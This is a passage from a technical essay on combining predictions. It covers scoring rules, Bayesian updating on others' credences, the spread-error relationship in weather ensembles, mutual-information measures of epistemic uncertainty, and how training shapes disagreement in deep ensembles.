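The square-root penalty is also an odd way to score beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* describes a 1998 argument by Joyce that credences, the probabilities a person gives to claims, must obey the laws of probability. The argument assumes that every legitimate measure of inaccuracy is strictly convex. Philosophers in this field now more often assume only that the measure is a strictly proper scoring rule. The spherical score is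 proper but its loss isn't convex, so propriety alone doesn't guarantee that the average opinion's loss is no higher than the average loss of the individual opinions.

Levinstein's *A Pragmatist's Guide to Epistemic Utility* links the choice of scoring rule to the decisions a person expects to face. Suppose, for example, that a ticket pays £1 if a lesion is malignant, its price is equally likely to be anything from £0 to £1, and a doctor buys it whenever the price is below her probability $p$. If the lesion is malignant, she misses a profit when the price is between $p$ and £1, and her average loss over all prices is $(1-p)^2/2$. If it is benign, she loses what she paid for the ticket, which averages $p^2/2$ over all prices. In both cases her loss is half the Brier score, so it is convex in $p$.

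But if the price is always 50p, her loss depends only on whether her probability is above or below one half. The loss is then a step function, like classification error, and averaging her probability with her colleagues' can make it worse. Convex losses suit people who will use a belief for many different decisions, or who don't yet know how they will use it.

### Averaging or updating

Even with a convex loss, averaging may not be the best use of other people's opinions. According to the equal weight view in the philosophy of disagreement, a person should give her own opinion the same weight as those of her epistemic peers, people as well placed to judge as she is. On the standard interpretation, which Weber compares with Bayesian updating, this means adopting the arithmetic mean of everyone's credences.

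Suppose half of all lesions of some type are malignant, and a test is positive for 80% of the malignant ones and 20% of the benign ones. Two doctors test separate samples from the same lesion, and both get a positive result. Each doctor now believes the lesion is malignant with probability 0.8, so the average of their opinions is also 0.8. But a positive result is four times as likely from a malignant lesion as from a benign one. If the two tests err independently, two positive results raise the odds of malignancy from even to 16 to 1, which is a probability of $16/17$, or about 0.94.

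The expected Brier scores, counting all the combinations of results that the two tests could give, are as follows.

| What the patient relies on | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|
| One doctor picked at random | 0.160 |
| The average of both doctors' probabilities | 0.131 |
| A Bayesian update on both tests | 0.118 |

By Jensen's inequality, averaging people's opinions does no worse in expectation than picking one at random, but it does worse than updating on each opinion as evidence. If two doctors give the same probability for a diagnosis, their average is that same probability, even though the second doctor's agreement is new evidence.

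The patient doesn't need to see the test results to do this. From two probabilities $p$ and $q$, she can calculate

$$\frac{pq}{pq + (1-p)(1-q)}.$$

Philosophers call this rule upco. *Updating on the evidence of others* (2024) explains that, for opinions about objective chances, upco effectively adds the other person's evidence to one's own. In *Updating on the Credences of Others* (2016), Easwaran, Fenton-Glynn and colleagues defend a family of rules under which several people's reports can raise a credence above every one of those reports. They call this synergy and consider it a flaw in other rules that they can't produce it. An average can't produce synergy because it always lies between the lowest and highest opinions.

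Updating requires more knowledge than averaging does. If both doctors had read the same test result, 0.8 would be the right answer, and multiplying the odds would count that result twice. People who learn only each other's conclusions often can't tell how much their evidence overlaps.

Updating also gives up a guarantee that averaging has. *Aggregating for accuracy* (2022) proves that, under squared error, the plain average is the only combination of estimates that does at least as well as a random pick whatever the true value is. Suppose two people estimate a quantity as 10 and 20, and a third person combines their estimates into 16. If the truth is 2, her squared error is 196, while a random pick between the two has an average squared error of 194. The proof lets the true value be any number. For yes-or-no questions, some other combinations also have this guarantee, but Upco doesn't. If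 the lesion is benign despite two positive tests, updating has a squared error of 0.89, compared with 0.64 for either doctor. The patient accepts that risk because updating has a lower expected loss.

### What averaging does to human estimates

*Crowds Are Wise (And One's A Crowd)* reports a survey in which about 6,900 readers of the blog *Astral Codex Ten* guessed the distance from Paris to Moscow, which is 2,486 km. The typical error was 918 km for one person and 714 km for the combined guess of two people paired at random. Because some answers were wildly wrong, the author used geometric means both to combine the guesses and to summarise the absolute errors.

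Jensen's inequality doesn't guarantee an improvement on that measure, because a geometric mean of errors depends on the average of their logarithms, and the logarithm is concave. If two people guess 3,000 and 4,000 km, the geometric mean of their errors is 882 km, but the geometric mean of their guesses is off by 978 km. The fall to 714 km therefore depended on these particular guesses, many of which must have fallen on opposite sides of the true value. It also comes from a single question, and other questions could give quite different results.

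The respondents also made a second guess of their own. The typical error was 918 km for the first guesses, 967 km for the second guesses, and 916 km for the arithmetic mean of each person's two guesses. Averaging barely reduced the error because people mostly repeat their own errors, which leaves little to cancel.

*Crowds Are Wise (And One's A Crowd)* summarises a much larger study by Van Dolder and Van den Assem, which used several hundred thousand players' guesses of the number of objects in a container at a Dutch casino. Averaging two people's guesses instead of using one person's roughly halved the error, and averaging ten people's removed about 90% of it. Unlimited guesses from one person would do only about as well as single guesses from two people. The formula for the variance of an average gives the same figures if different people's errors are independent and one person's repeated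 guesses have a correlation of about one half. The longer a player waited before guessing again, the less correlated the two guesses were and the more averaging helped.

Forecasts of political events are closer to the disagreements that the modesty argument is about. Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues used four years of such forecasts in *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators*. The forecasts came from the Good Judgment Project, whose thousands of volunteers competed in tournaments sponsored by a research agency of the US intelligence community. One question, from September 2011, was whether Serbia would become a candidate for European Union membership within four months.

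To find out why averaging helps, they fitted a statistical model to the forecasts and outcomes. In the model, each forecaster picks up some signals that bear on the event and others that don't. The model divides any change in the expected Brier score among bias, information and noise. Bias is a systematic tendency to put the chance of change too high or too low. Information measures how closely a forecaster's signals track the ones that decide the event, and noise is the remaining variation.

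For untrained people working alone, 30 days before the outcome was known, averaging probabilities improved the expected Brier score by 0.07 by reducing noise. It also worsened the score by 0.02 by increasing bias and losing information, so the net improvement was about 0.05. These components depend on the model, since nobody can observe the signals directly. The extra bias arises because a probability near 1 has more room to fall than to rise, and one near 0 the reverse, so noise pulls the average towards 0.5. Dropping enough of the highest and lowest forecasts before averaging removed nearly all of this bias, but using larger crowds did not.

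As with the doctors, averaging loses information by treating all disagreement as noise, even when people differ because they know different things. Satopää and colleagues also tested a Bayesian method that attributes part of the disagreement to separate evidence and moves the combined forecast further from 0.5. With only five untrained forecasters, it improved accuracy as much as the best form of averaging, and its accuracy improved more than averaging's did as the crowd grew.

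## When disagreement equals the expected error

By the ambiguity decomposition, an ensemble's squared error is its members' average loss minus their disagreement. So if two ensembles have the same average loss, the one whose members disagree more is more accurate. Yet people who use ensembles usually treat disagreement as a warning that the prediction may be wrong.

When McAfee and Barnes used neural networks to forecast El Niño in climate simulations, the networks' errors grew as the climate warmed, and their rising disagreement was a sign of this. Because disagreement is also the gain in Brier score from averaging, averaging helped more as the forecasts got worse.

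### Comparing one case with another

The first reading involves comparing ensembles with the same average loss. A doctor who treats disagreement as a warning is instead comparing lesions, and the average loss varies from one lesion to the next. It will often be high where the models disagree, because an unusual lesion can both spread the predictions out and move them further from the truth.

Write $A$ for the average loss on a case, $D$ for the disagreement and $E$ for the ensemble loss. On every case $E = A - D$, so across cases

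$$\operatorname{Cov}(E, D) = \operatorname{Cov}(A, D) - \operatorname{Var}(D).$$

The ensemble's error tends to rise with disagreement only if a straight line fitted to the average loss against the disagreement has a slope greater than 1. The slope is greater than 1 exactly when the covariance of the average loss with the disagreement exceeds the variance of the disagreement.

Suppose a clinic sees two kinds of lesion equally often, and the models' disagreement is 0.02 on the first kind and 0.06 on the second. If the average loss is 0.10 on the first kind and 0.22 on the second, the ensemble loss is 0.08 on the first and 0.16 on the second, so disagreement is a useful warning. If the average loss on the second kind is only 0.12, its ensemble loss is 0.06, and a doctor who sought second opinions where the models disagreed more would be choosing the lesions on which the ensemble does better.

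The algebra doesn't determine which of these happens. A developer with labelled cases can calculate both sides of the condition, but she needs a further assumption to infer the size of the error from the disagreement.

### When the truth could be another member

One such assumption, which makes the warning exact, is that the true value $y$ is exchangeable with the members' predictions, so that someone shown all $M + 1$ numbers in random order could only guess which was the truth. This holds if the members are independent draws from a Bayesian posterior whose model and prior are correct, because the truth is then one more draw from the same posterior.

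Every pair of these numbers has the same expected squared difference, which we can call $2v$. A member's loss is its squared difference from the truth, so the expected average loss is $2v$. The usual sample variance, which divides by $M - 1$, equals half the mean squared difference between two members, so its expected value is $v$. The disagreement in the decomposition divides by $M$ instead, which makes its expected value $(1 - 1/M)v$. Subtracting this from the average loss gives

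$$\mathbb{E}(\bar p - y)^2 = 2v - \left(1 - \frac1M\right)v = \left(1 + \frac1M\right)v.$$

With five members and an expected sample variance of 4, the average loss is 8, the disagreement is 3.2, and the expected squared error of the average is 4.8.

As the ensemble grows, the disagreement and the ensemble's expected error both approach $v$. Averaging then removes half of the average loss, so the disagreement measures both the gain from averaging and the error that remains.

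The formula gives an expected error, but the error in a single case can be very different. *A probabilistic approach to forecast the uncertainty with ensemble spread* (2015) points out that even perfectly reliable forecasts with the same spread have widely varying errors. If the five-member ensemble predicts temperatures and its errors follow a normal distribution, about 35% of its forecasts miss by less than one degree and 7% by more than four. Five members also give only a rough estimate of the variance. If the predictions are normally distributed with a true variance of 4, the sample variance has a standard deviation of 2.8.

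The true proportion of malignant lesions among those that look like this one could be exchangeable with predictions of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, but a diagnosis coded as 0 or 1 can't be. The three predictions have a sample variance of 0.09, so the formula estimates the squared distance between the ensemble's prediction and that proportion at 0.12. The noise in the diagnosis itself adds to the Brier score. The estimate is only good if the trained networks resemble posterior draws closely enough, which depends on how they were trained.

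### How weather forecasters check the match

Weather services make ensembles by running a forecast model many times from slightly different starting conditions, often with small random changes to the model. Leutbecher's *Diagnosis of Ensemble Forecasting Systems*, a 2009 seminar paper from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, describes how forecasters compare the ensemble's spread (the standard deviation of its members) with the error of its average. Leutbecher derives the factor $1 + 1/M$ by assuming that the members and the truth are independent draws from one distribution.

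The comparison requires many forecasts, because each has only one outcome, and a correction for the size of the ensemble. If forecasters divide by $M$ when they calculate the variance, the expected squared error of a perfect ensemble is $(M+1)/(M-1)$ times the variance. This factor is 1.5 for five members and 1.04 for 50.

Spread can match error on average without containing useful information about a particular day. A forecaster who always issues the historical range of temperatures for the time of year can pass this test, although her spread is the same before a calm day as before a storm. Leutbecher therefore also sorts the forecasts by their spread, divides them into 20 equal groups and compares spread with error in each group. With a small ensemble, the group with the largest spread will include cases in which a few members are far apart by chance, so even a perfect ensemble would seem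 to overstate its errors there.

Leutbecher applied the stricter test to four global ensembles for the winter of 2008–09. In one-day forecasts, three of them had too much spread where the spread was large and too little where it was small. The Canadian ensemble's spread matched its error best, but its averaged forecasts had the largest errors. A good match means only that the spread is a good estimate of the expected error.

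*Assessing the ensemble spread-error relationship* (2014) examined forecasts of temperature in the western United States and of the flow of the Brahmaputra River. Statistical corrections could make the relationship between spread and error as reliable as that of a perfect ensemble, but they also removed some of the information that might have been in the changing spread.

### Passing the test for the wrong reasons

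Exchangeability implies that spread and error match, but the reverse is not true. Dirkson and Buehner (2025), in *Are we misdiagnosing ensemble forecast reliability?*, show that the expected difference between them is

$$\left(1+\frac1M\right)\mathbb{E}[s^2] - \mathbb{E}(\bar p - y)^2 = -b^2 + \Delta_{\text{var}} - 2\Delta_{\text{cov}},$$

where $s^2$ is the sample variance of the members. The bias $b$ is the difference between the members' long-run mean and the truth's. $\Delta_{\text{var}}$ is how much more a member varies over time than the truth does, and $\Delta_{\text{cov}}$ is the covariance between two members minus the covariance between a member and the truth. If the truth is exchangeable with the members, all three are zero. But they can also cancel.

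In one of their simulations, the truth has a variance of 1 over time and each member has a variance of 4. The covariance is 3.3 between two members and 1.8 between a member and the truth. The excess variance and twice the excess covariance are both 3, so the spread and the error of a large ensemble match, with both variances equal to 0.7. Yet the forecasts typically depart from normal by twice as much as the weather does. When the ensemble predicts unusual heat, the true temperature tends to be among its least extreme members. A forecaster could have corrected for this.

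Dirkson and Buehner found a similar pattern in two months of five-day summer temperature forecasts from Canada's operational ensemble. Over much of the southeastern United States, the members varied too much over time. But after the researchers removed the mean bias, the test result was close to perfect because the excess variance and excess covariance roughly cancelled.

A failed test can also lead forecasters to the wrong repair. Suppose the members again have twice the standard deviation of the truth, but the correlation is 0.9 between any two members and between each member and the truth. The error is then larger than the spread, and forecasters often respond by adding random noise to the members. It is better to halve every member's departure from normal, even though this reduces the spread. For a large ensemble, the results are as follows.

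| | Variance of the members | Squared error of the average |
|---|---|---|
| Original forecasts | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| After adding noise | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| After halving the departures | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Both repairs make the spread match the error, but only halving the departures improves the forecast. Dirkson and Buehner recommend checking the bias, the variance over time and the correlations separately.

### An error that every member shares

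The simplest way for the match to fail is through a shared error. Suppose ten members have independent errors with a variance of 1, but all of them come from a recipe that overestimates the true value by 3. The expected squared error of their average is

$$3^2 + \frac{1}{10} = 9.1.$$

The expected sample variance is 1. A user who assumed exchangeability would expect a squared error of 1.1, about an eighth of the actual error. Increasing the ensemble to 100 members makes the variance estimate more precise, but its expected value is still 1, and the error falls only to 9.01.

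If past forecasts have all been about 3 too high, a forecaster can subtract 3 from the next one. This correction works only if the bias is the same in new cases. Leutbecher advises correcting for bias before comparing spread with error. Increasing the spread until it matches the error would hide the bias without making the average any more accurate.

A shared error can also look like noise. *Position* gives an example of a deep ensemble whose networks each predict a value and the variance of the noise around it. In one region the data had very little noise, but the true curve was hard to learn, and the networks made much the same error. They disagreed little there, but their noise estimates were much too high.

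This happens because a network learns the noise variance from its own prediction errors. With a bias of 3 and a true noise variance of 1, it would learn a noise variance of about 10. A user who took that figure as aleatoric uncertainty would conclude that better training could not help, even though nine tenths of it came from the model's bias.

### Splitting the total uncertainty

A classification network already expresses some uncertainty through its probabilities, and an ensemble adds the disagreement between networks. Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, combine the two with a quadratic measure of uncertainty,

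$$U(p) = 1 - \sum_k p(k)^2.$$

This is the Brier score, summed over all classes, that a forecaster expects if her probabilities are correct. It is zero if she is certain. The uncertainty of the averaged prediction then has two parts:

$$U(\bar p) = \frac1M\sum_i U(p_i) + \text{disagreement}.$$

The three lesion models have uncertainties of 0.18, 0.48 and 0.42, with a mean of 0.36. Their disagreement is 0.06 for each class, or 0.12 for both together. The mean uncertainty and the total disagreement add up to 0.48, which is the uncertainty of their averaged prediction, 0.6.

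Many researchers use entropy instead, which is the log loss that a forecaster expects if her probabilities are correct:

$$H(p) = -\sum_k p(k)\ln p(k).$$

Entropy calculated with natural logarithms is measured in nats. The averaged prediction has an entropy of 0.673 nats, and the individual models' predictions have a mean entropy of 0.536 nats. The difference of 0.137 nats measures the models' disagreement. Information theorists call it the mutual information between the diagnosis and the choice of model. It is how much learning which model is right would reduce uncertainty about the diagnosis, on average. Neural network researchers usually call the mean entropy aleatoric uncertainty and the mutual information epistemic uncertainty.

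In *Subjective Risk Decomposition*, Alamri, Caprio and Brown (2026) derive both splits from one identity that holds for any strictly proper loss. The last term has the same meaning in both splits. Suppose one of the three models, chosen at random, gives the true probability, but the doctor doesn't know which. If model A is right, using the average of 0.6 instead of A's 0.9 adds 0.226 nats to her expected log loss. If C is right, using the average adds 0.184, and if B is right it adds nothing. The mean of these increases is the mutual information, 0.137.

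The doctor's expected losses under this assumption depend on what she uses.

| Prediction used | Brier score, summed over both classes | Log loss |
|---|---|---|
| A model picked at random | 0.60 | 0.841 |
| The average of all three | 0.48 | 0.673 |
| The model that is right | 0.36 | 0.536 |

Under the Brier score, averaging gives a loss 0.12 lower than picking a model at random and 0.12 higher than using the right model. This is the earlier result for exchangeable truths, with the true probability in place of the true temperature. Under log loss, averaging is 0.168 better than a random pick and 0.137 worse than the right model. These differ because using A's prediction when C is right adds more loss than using C's when A is right.

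All of this assumes that one of the models is right. Alamri and colleagues add a third term, grounding, for the difference between the averaged prediction and the true probabilities. For squared error on a single probability, this term is 0.04 if 80% of such lesions are malignant, the same as the bias in the earlier example. Calculating it requires the true proportion as well as the predictions.

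### Criticism of mutual information

*probly* (2026), a paper on software for uncertainty estimation, describes the entropy split as standard practice but notes criticism of it and alternatives based on variances, distances and other scoring rules. Some critics have listed properties that a measure of epistemic uncertainty should have and shown that mutual information lacks them. *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) summarises three such objections from work published in 2023.

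First, mutual information isn't highest under complete ignorance. If the members of a huge ensemble spread evenly over every probability from 0 to 1, their mutual information is 0.193 nats. If half of them give a probability of 0 and the other half give 1, it is 0.693 nats. This makes sense as an expected loss, though it may seem odd as a measure of ignorance. Learning which member is right would settle the diagnosis completely in the second ensemble, but would usually leave a good deal of doubt in the first.

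Another objection is that mutual information changes when all the predictions shift by the same amount. Two models that give probabilities of 0.45 and 0.55 have a mutual information of 0.005 nats. Two that give 0.01 and 0.11 are just as far apart, but their mutual information is 0.026 nats. Alamri and colleagues prove that only quadratic measures, such as the variance, are unaffected by such shifts. Whether a measure should be unaffected depends on how the prediction is used. A doctor may well care more about the difference between a 1% and an 11% risk of cancer than between 45% and 55%.

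Mutual information must rise when the predictions spread further around the same average, so the summary's remaining objection, that it need not, is mistaken. The entropy of the average stays the same, while the members' mean entropy falls because entropy is concave. *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* prefers a variance-based split and treats it as free of all three problems. The variance does ignore shifts, but it is also higher for predictions split into two opposed groups than for evenly spread ones.

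A 2025 finding in the same paper raises a more practical concern. Existing estimators of epistemic uncertainty did little better than chance when the outcomes themselves were substantially uncertain. Many medical cases have this kind of uncertainty, since a photograph often isn't enough to determine the diagnosis.

Textbooks often define epistemic uncertainty as the part that more training data would remove, and researchers measure it by mutual information. Young (2026) proves in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* that the definition and the measure can contradict each other, even for a perfect Bayesian.

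The proof uses a small example. A hidden fact is equally likely to be 0 or 1. All the training data come from one setting, where every label is a fair coin toss. In a second setting, every label equals the hidden fact. A Bayesian predicting a label in the second setting can only answer 50%. The mutual information is 0.693 nats, which is all of her uncertainty. No amount of data from the first setting will reduce it, but a single label from the second would remove it.

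The problem remains even if training examples occasionally come from the second setting. If each example has a one-in-a-thousand chance of coming from it, a training set of 1,000 has a 37% chance of containing none. Young therefore separates epistemic uncertainty that more data of the same kind would reduce from the kind that only data from somewhere else would reduce.

New data can even increase the mutual information. Suppose the hidden fact and the label are two independent coin tosses, so knowing one doesn't help predict the other. A sensor then reveals whether they match. The label is as uncertain as before, but learning the hidden fact would now determine it, so the mutual information rises from zero to 0.693 nats.

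Young accepts that the contradiction disappears if "reducible" means reducible by some data, wherever they come from, but points out that this gives up the definition people use when they decide to collect more examples of the same kind. For the dermatologist, high mutual information means that knowing which model is right would help her, but another thousand photographs from the same hospital might not.

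### A frequentist account

Mutual information is a Bayesian quantity, because it needs a probability distribution over the possible models. In frequentist statistics the correct model is fixed, and randomness comes from the data and the training procedure. Jain and Bates (2025), in *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*, connect the two approaches. They show that with plenty of data and two classes, the mutual information is approximately

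$$\frac{\operatorname{Var}(p)}{2\,p(1-p)},$$

where the variance is that of the fitted model's prediction over different training sets, and $p$ is the true probability. The variance shrinks in proportion to the number of training examples. Putting the lesion models' variance and average into the formula gives $0.06/0.48 = 0.125$, not far from the exact 0.137.

This suggests a way to estimate mutual information without a prior. Jain and Bates give each training example a random weight, retrain the model, and repeat this many times. They subtract the mean entropy of the individual models' predictions from the entropy of the averaged prediction. As the data grow, the ratio of the Bayesian mutual information to this estimate approaches 1.

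When the models are neural networks, the estimate splits into a part that comes from reweighting the data and a part that comes from the random seeds. A deep ensemble changes only the seeds, so it can capture only the second part. To compare the two parts, Jain and Bates trained one ensemble on the original data and others on reweighted versions of it, for four classification tasks, including a skin lesion task with only 900 training images.

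| Task | Data part, relative to seed part | Deep ensemble's estimate, relative to seed part |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 0.11 | 0.98 |
| ImageNet photographs | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| News topics | 0.37 | 0.88 |
| Skin lesions | 0.66 | 0.84 |

The seed part was larger in all four tasks, and deep ensembles ranked the test cases in nearly the same order as the seed part did. Jain and Bates conclude that deep ensembles work because they capture most of the epistemic uncertainty. That fits the CIFAR-10 result, where, judging from the figures, the ensemble captured almost 90% of the full estimate, but for the skin lesions it captured only about half.

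The theory behind this conclusion is also weaker than the experiments suggest, because the proof assumes that the model is correct and that the data determine its parameters. Jain and Bates acknowledge that both assumptions are doubtful for neural networks. If the data did determine the parameters and training always found the best fit, changing the seed would make no difference. The large effect of the seed in the experiments is therefore evidence that the conditions of the proof don't hold.

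Jain and Bates suggest that training a larger ensemble may reduce uncertainty more than collecting more data would. Averaging a large enough ensemble removes nearly all the variation from the seeds, but its members still disagree as much as before. Their disagreement then measures an error that the averaged prediction no longer contains. The disagreement is still a useful warning if the cases where the seeds matter most are also those with the largest remaining errors.

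## How training decides how much the members disagree

If an ensemble's members are draws from a correct Bayesian posterior, their disagreement matches the expected error of their average. Networks trained from different random seeds are not such draws, because a posterior depends only on the prior and the data, while the networks' spread also depends on their initial weights and how long they trained. A developer can therefore change the disagreement by changing a training setting, without learning anything new about lesions.

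Young proves this for two opposite cases. In the first, training has a single best solution that all the members reach, so their disagreement disappears. In the second, many solutions fit the data equally well, and the disagreement comes from what training leaves of the members' random starting weights.

### One best solution

The first proof uses a noisy version of the earlier example with a hidden fact, in which all the training labels are fair coin tosses. In the second setting, the task is to predict a label that now matches the hidden fact only 90% of the time.

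For a Bayesian, the probability that this label is 1 is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.9. Her average prediction is 0.5, which has an entropy of 0.693 nats. If she knew the hidden fact, the entropy would be 0.325 nats. The difference, 0.368 nats, is the mutual information.

An ensemble of posterior draws would represent this correctly, because about half its members would predict 0.1 and the others 0.9. But training eliminates such members. The networks in this proof are trained on many simulated problems, each with its own hidden fact. Across these problems the label is 1 half the time, and nothing in a network's input helps to predict when. A network that always predicts 0.9 has an expected log loss of 1.204, compared with 0.693 for one that always predicts 0.5, so every well-trained member predicts 0.5.

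In an experiment repeated ten times, Young trained ensembles of eight small networks on this problem. The mutual information calculated from the members' predictions averaged 0.231 nats early in training and fell to 0.00035 by the end, while the true value was 0.368 throughout. The early figure was closer to the true value only by accident, since it came from the random starting weights.

The collapse does not harm the averaged prediction, which is 0.5, the best possible answer. The ensemble's total uncertainty of 0.693 nats is also correct. Only the split of that uncertainty is wrong, because it counts the whole total as noise, although labels from the second setting could remove about half of it. Comparing the predicted probabilities with how often the label is 1 would not reveal this error.

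The theorem assumes that the networks can represent the best prediction, that there is only one, and that training gets arbitrarily close to it. These assumptions are reasonable for systems that learn from a huge number of simulated tasks and then take a whole dataset as input. They fit a deep ensemble trained on one hospital's photographs less well, because those photographs don't determine what the networks should predict for a very different image, so the members can disagree about it.

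### Many solutions that fit

The second proof covers this situation for a linear model, which multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose there are two weights and one training example, with features (1, 0) and an outcome of 3. Training moves the first weight to 3. The second weight has no effect on the error, so training leaves it at its random starting value, $w_2$. For a new case with features (1, 2), the model predicts $3 + 2w_2$. If the starting weights have standard deviation $\alpha$, the variance of this prediction across seeds is $4\alpha^2$.

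For any number of weights and examples, Young shows that the variance at a new input $x$ is

$$\alpha^2\,\lVert P x\rVert^2,$$

where $Px$ is the part of $x$ at right angles to all the training inputs. In the example this part is (0, 2), and its squared length is 4.

The correct variance depends on what one believed about the weights before seeing the data. If the prior gives each weight an independent normal distribution with variance $\tau^2$, the posterior variance is $\tau^2\lVert Px\rVert^2$. The ensemble's disagreement is $(\alpha/\tau)^2$ times this variance. With $\tau = 1$, starting weights with a standard deviation of 0.1 make the disagreement 100 times too small, and a standard deviation of 10 makes it 100 times too large.

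Young checked the formula with 60 weights, 20 training examples and ensembles of 256 members. Across starting scales spanning a factor of about 300, the median discrepancy was 1.9%. The disagreement equalled the correct variance only when the starting scale matched the prior's.

In the linear model with this prior, the disagreement has the wrong size but still ranks new cases correctly by epistemic uncertainty, because the factor $(\alpha/\tau)^2$ is the same for every case. A developer could correct the size using labelled cases. Young's conclusion that disagreement tracks the training procedure instead of epistemic uncertainty therefore goes too far for this model. If the prior allows some weights to vary much more than others, though, the ranking can be wrong too.

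The proof also assumes that outcomes have no noise and that training continues until the fit is perfect, but developers often stop training early or penalise large weights. Young places ordinary ensembles somewhere between the two cases, though the theorems don't determine how much the members of these ensembles disagree.

### Very wide networks

He, Lakshminarayanan and Teh (2020), in *Bayesian Deep Ensembles via the Neural Tangent Kernel*, study networks with extremely wide layers. These networks behave almost like linear models during training, so the distribution of their trained predictions can be calculated. It depends on two functions of a pair of inputs. One is the covariance of an untrained network's outputs on the two inputs. The other, the neural tangent kernel, measures how much a training step on one input changes the prediction for the other.

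With squared error, the trained networks are posterior draws only if these two functions are proportional. They are proportional in the linear model, so the right starting scale gives the right answer there. They are not proportional in a standard network that trains all its layers, so multiplying the starting outputs by a constant does not make the ensemble a sample from a posterior.

The width of ordinary networks also affects how much they disagree. Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, trained networks of different widths to recognise handwritten digits. The wider networks were about as accurate as the narrow ones, but their mutual information, which measures disagreement, was lower. Yet ranking inputs by mutual information separated digits from pictures of clothing slightly better with the wider networks.

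Kirsch suggests that a wide network may act as an ensemble of smaller ones. If so, comparing two wide networks is like comparing the averages of two ensembles, which disagree much less than two of the smaller networks would because averaging reduces variance. Kirsch recovered some of the missing disagreement by extracting smaller models from large trained networks. This supports the idea, but Kirsch acknowledges that other explanations are possible.

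In the formula that He and colleagues use, each trained network has a part that depends on its random starting weights, so even infinitely wide networks can disagree away from the training data. This contradicts Kirsch's description of infinitely wide networks as all reaching the same function, whatever their starting weights.

### Adding a random function to each member

One remedy is to build the prior into the ensemble. Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018), in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, build each member from two networks and add their outputs. One network has random weights that never change, and training adjusts the other until the sum fits the data. Where there are training data, the trainable network compensates for the random one. Elsewhere the random network still affects the prediction, and the members disagree because each has a different one.

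For linear models with normally distributed noise, they prove that a version of this method produces exact posterior draws. It needs noise in the training outcomes as well as a draw from the prior. Suppose an unknown quantity $\theta$ has a normal prior with mean 0 and variance 4, and a measurement with noise variance 1 gives 5. The posterior then has mean 4 and variance 0.8. To simulate one draw, add fresh noise of variance 1 to the measurement to get $\tilde y$, draw $\tilde\theta$ from the prior, and find the $\theta$ that minimises

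$$(\tilde y - \theta)^2 + \tfrac14(\tilde\theta - \theta)^2.$$

The solution is $\theta = (4\tilde y + \tilde\theta)/5$. Its mean is 4 and its variance is $(16 \times 1 + 4)/25 = 0.8$, as it should be. The noise contributes 0.64 to the variance and the prior draw contributes 0.16, so leaving out either would make the members agree too much. In a linear model, adding the prior draw as a fixed function and penalising the size of the trainable part gives the same result.

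Osband and colleagues tested the method with neural networks that learn by trial and error. In one task, an agent moves down a square grid, one row per step, and earns a reward only if it moves right every time. Each move to the right carries a small penalty, and the number of attempts needed by an agent that explores at random roughly doubles with each additional row. They used ensembles of 20 networks on grids of up to 60 rows. Only the ensembles with added random functions solved the large grids, and the time they needed grew roughly with the cube of the number of rows. Without those functions, members that have never received a reward may all learn to predict none. These results show that the added disagreement helps exploration, but they don't show that it equals the expected error.

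"Bayesian Deep Ensembles via the Neural Tangent Kernel" (He et al., 2020) extends the idea to very wide networks. Adding a suitable random function to each member makes the two functions of input pairs equal, and networks trained with squared error become exact posterior draws. The paper also proves that the resulting ensemble makes more cautious predictions than a standard one. The prior here comes from the network's design and need not reflect what a dermatologist would consider plausible.

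Choosing the prior is the main difficulty. Random functions that are too large or too small distort the disagreement, just as a badly chosen starting scale does. Osband and colleagues found that the size of the random functions affected performance, but did not settle which functions are suitable. The method also can't help where training has a single best solution. In Young's example with the hidden fact, the trainable networks would learn to cancel the random functions, and every member would again answer 0.5.

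### Graph networks that compute the same function

Ensembles of graph neural networks, which barely improved classification in the earlier results, are a practical example of too little disagreement. Vieira and colleagues tested them on eight datasets and repeated each experiment ten times. When the networks predicted numbers, the ensembles typically assigned the true outcomes about 5% more likelihood than a single network, and at most 14% more. Even the largest of these gains was smaller than the gain for images.

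Even this improvement owed little to the members' disagreement. Each network predicted a mean and a noise variance, and the ensemble's total variance was the average noise variance plus the variance of the means, which measures disagreement. Vieira and colleagues removed the variance of the means but kept the averaged mean. On two of three datasets the log loss hardly changed, so almost all the improvement there came from the more accurate mean.

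Their clearest failure was in predicting traffic speeds at points, called nodes, in a road network. For a continuous outcome, log loss uses the probability density at the true value.

| Method | Log loss | Root mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| The same normal distribution for every node | 1.37 | 16.4 |
| One graph network | 2.51 | 13.5 |
| Ensemble of five graph networks | 2.39 | 13.6 |
| Bayesian graph network | 1.32 | 13.4 |
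| Gaussian process, a model of smooth functions on the graph | 0.98 | 11.1 |

The ensemble predicted speeds better than the constant guess but had a much worse log loss, because it was overconfident. The Gaussian process had the best log loss, partly because its predictions were more accurate. The Bayesian graph network is a better comparison because its predictions were about as accurate as the ensemble's. Its much lower log loss suggests that the ensemble should have been less certain, although the Bayesian network also had to be smaller.

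The five networks computed almost the same function, and Vieira and colleagues checked whether this was because their weights were similar. They averaged the members' weights to make one network, and it generally did worse than a single member, which suggests that the weights were different.

They explain this by the way graph networks mix information between neighbours, which makes neighbouring predictions similar. Consider three nodes in a row, with known values of 0 and 2 at the ends. If a network that fits these values predicts $b$ for the middle node, the sum of squared differences between neighbours is

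$$b^2 + (2-b)^2 = 2 + 2(b-1)^2.$$

Call this sum the roughness of the prediction. If the networks' average roughness is at most 2.5, the average of $(b-1)^2$ is at most 0.25, so the variance of $b$ can't exceed 0.25 either. For any graph on which all the networks fit the known values exactly, the corresponding result is

$$\text{total variance} \le \frac{\rho - E_{\min}}{\lambda}.$$

Here $\rho$ is the limit on average roughness, $E_{\min}$ is the lowest roughness possible given the known values, and $\lambda$ is larger when the other nodes are better connected to the known ones. In the example, the bound is $(2.5 - 2)/2 = 0.25$.

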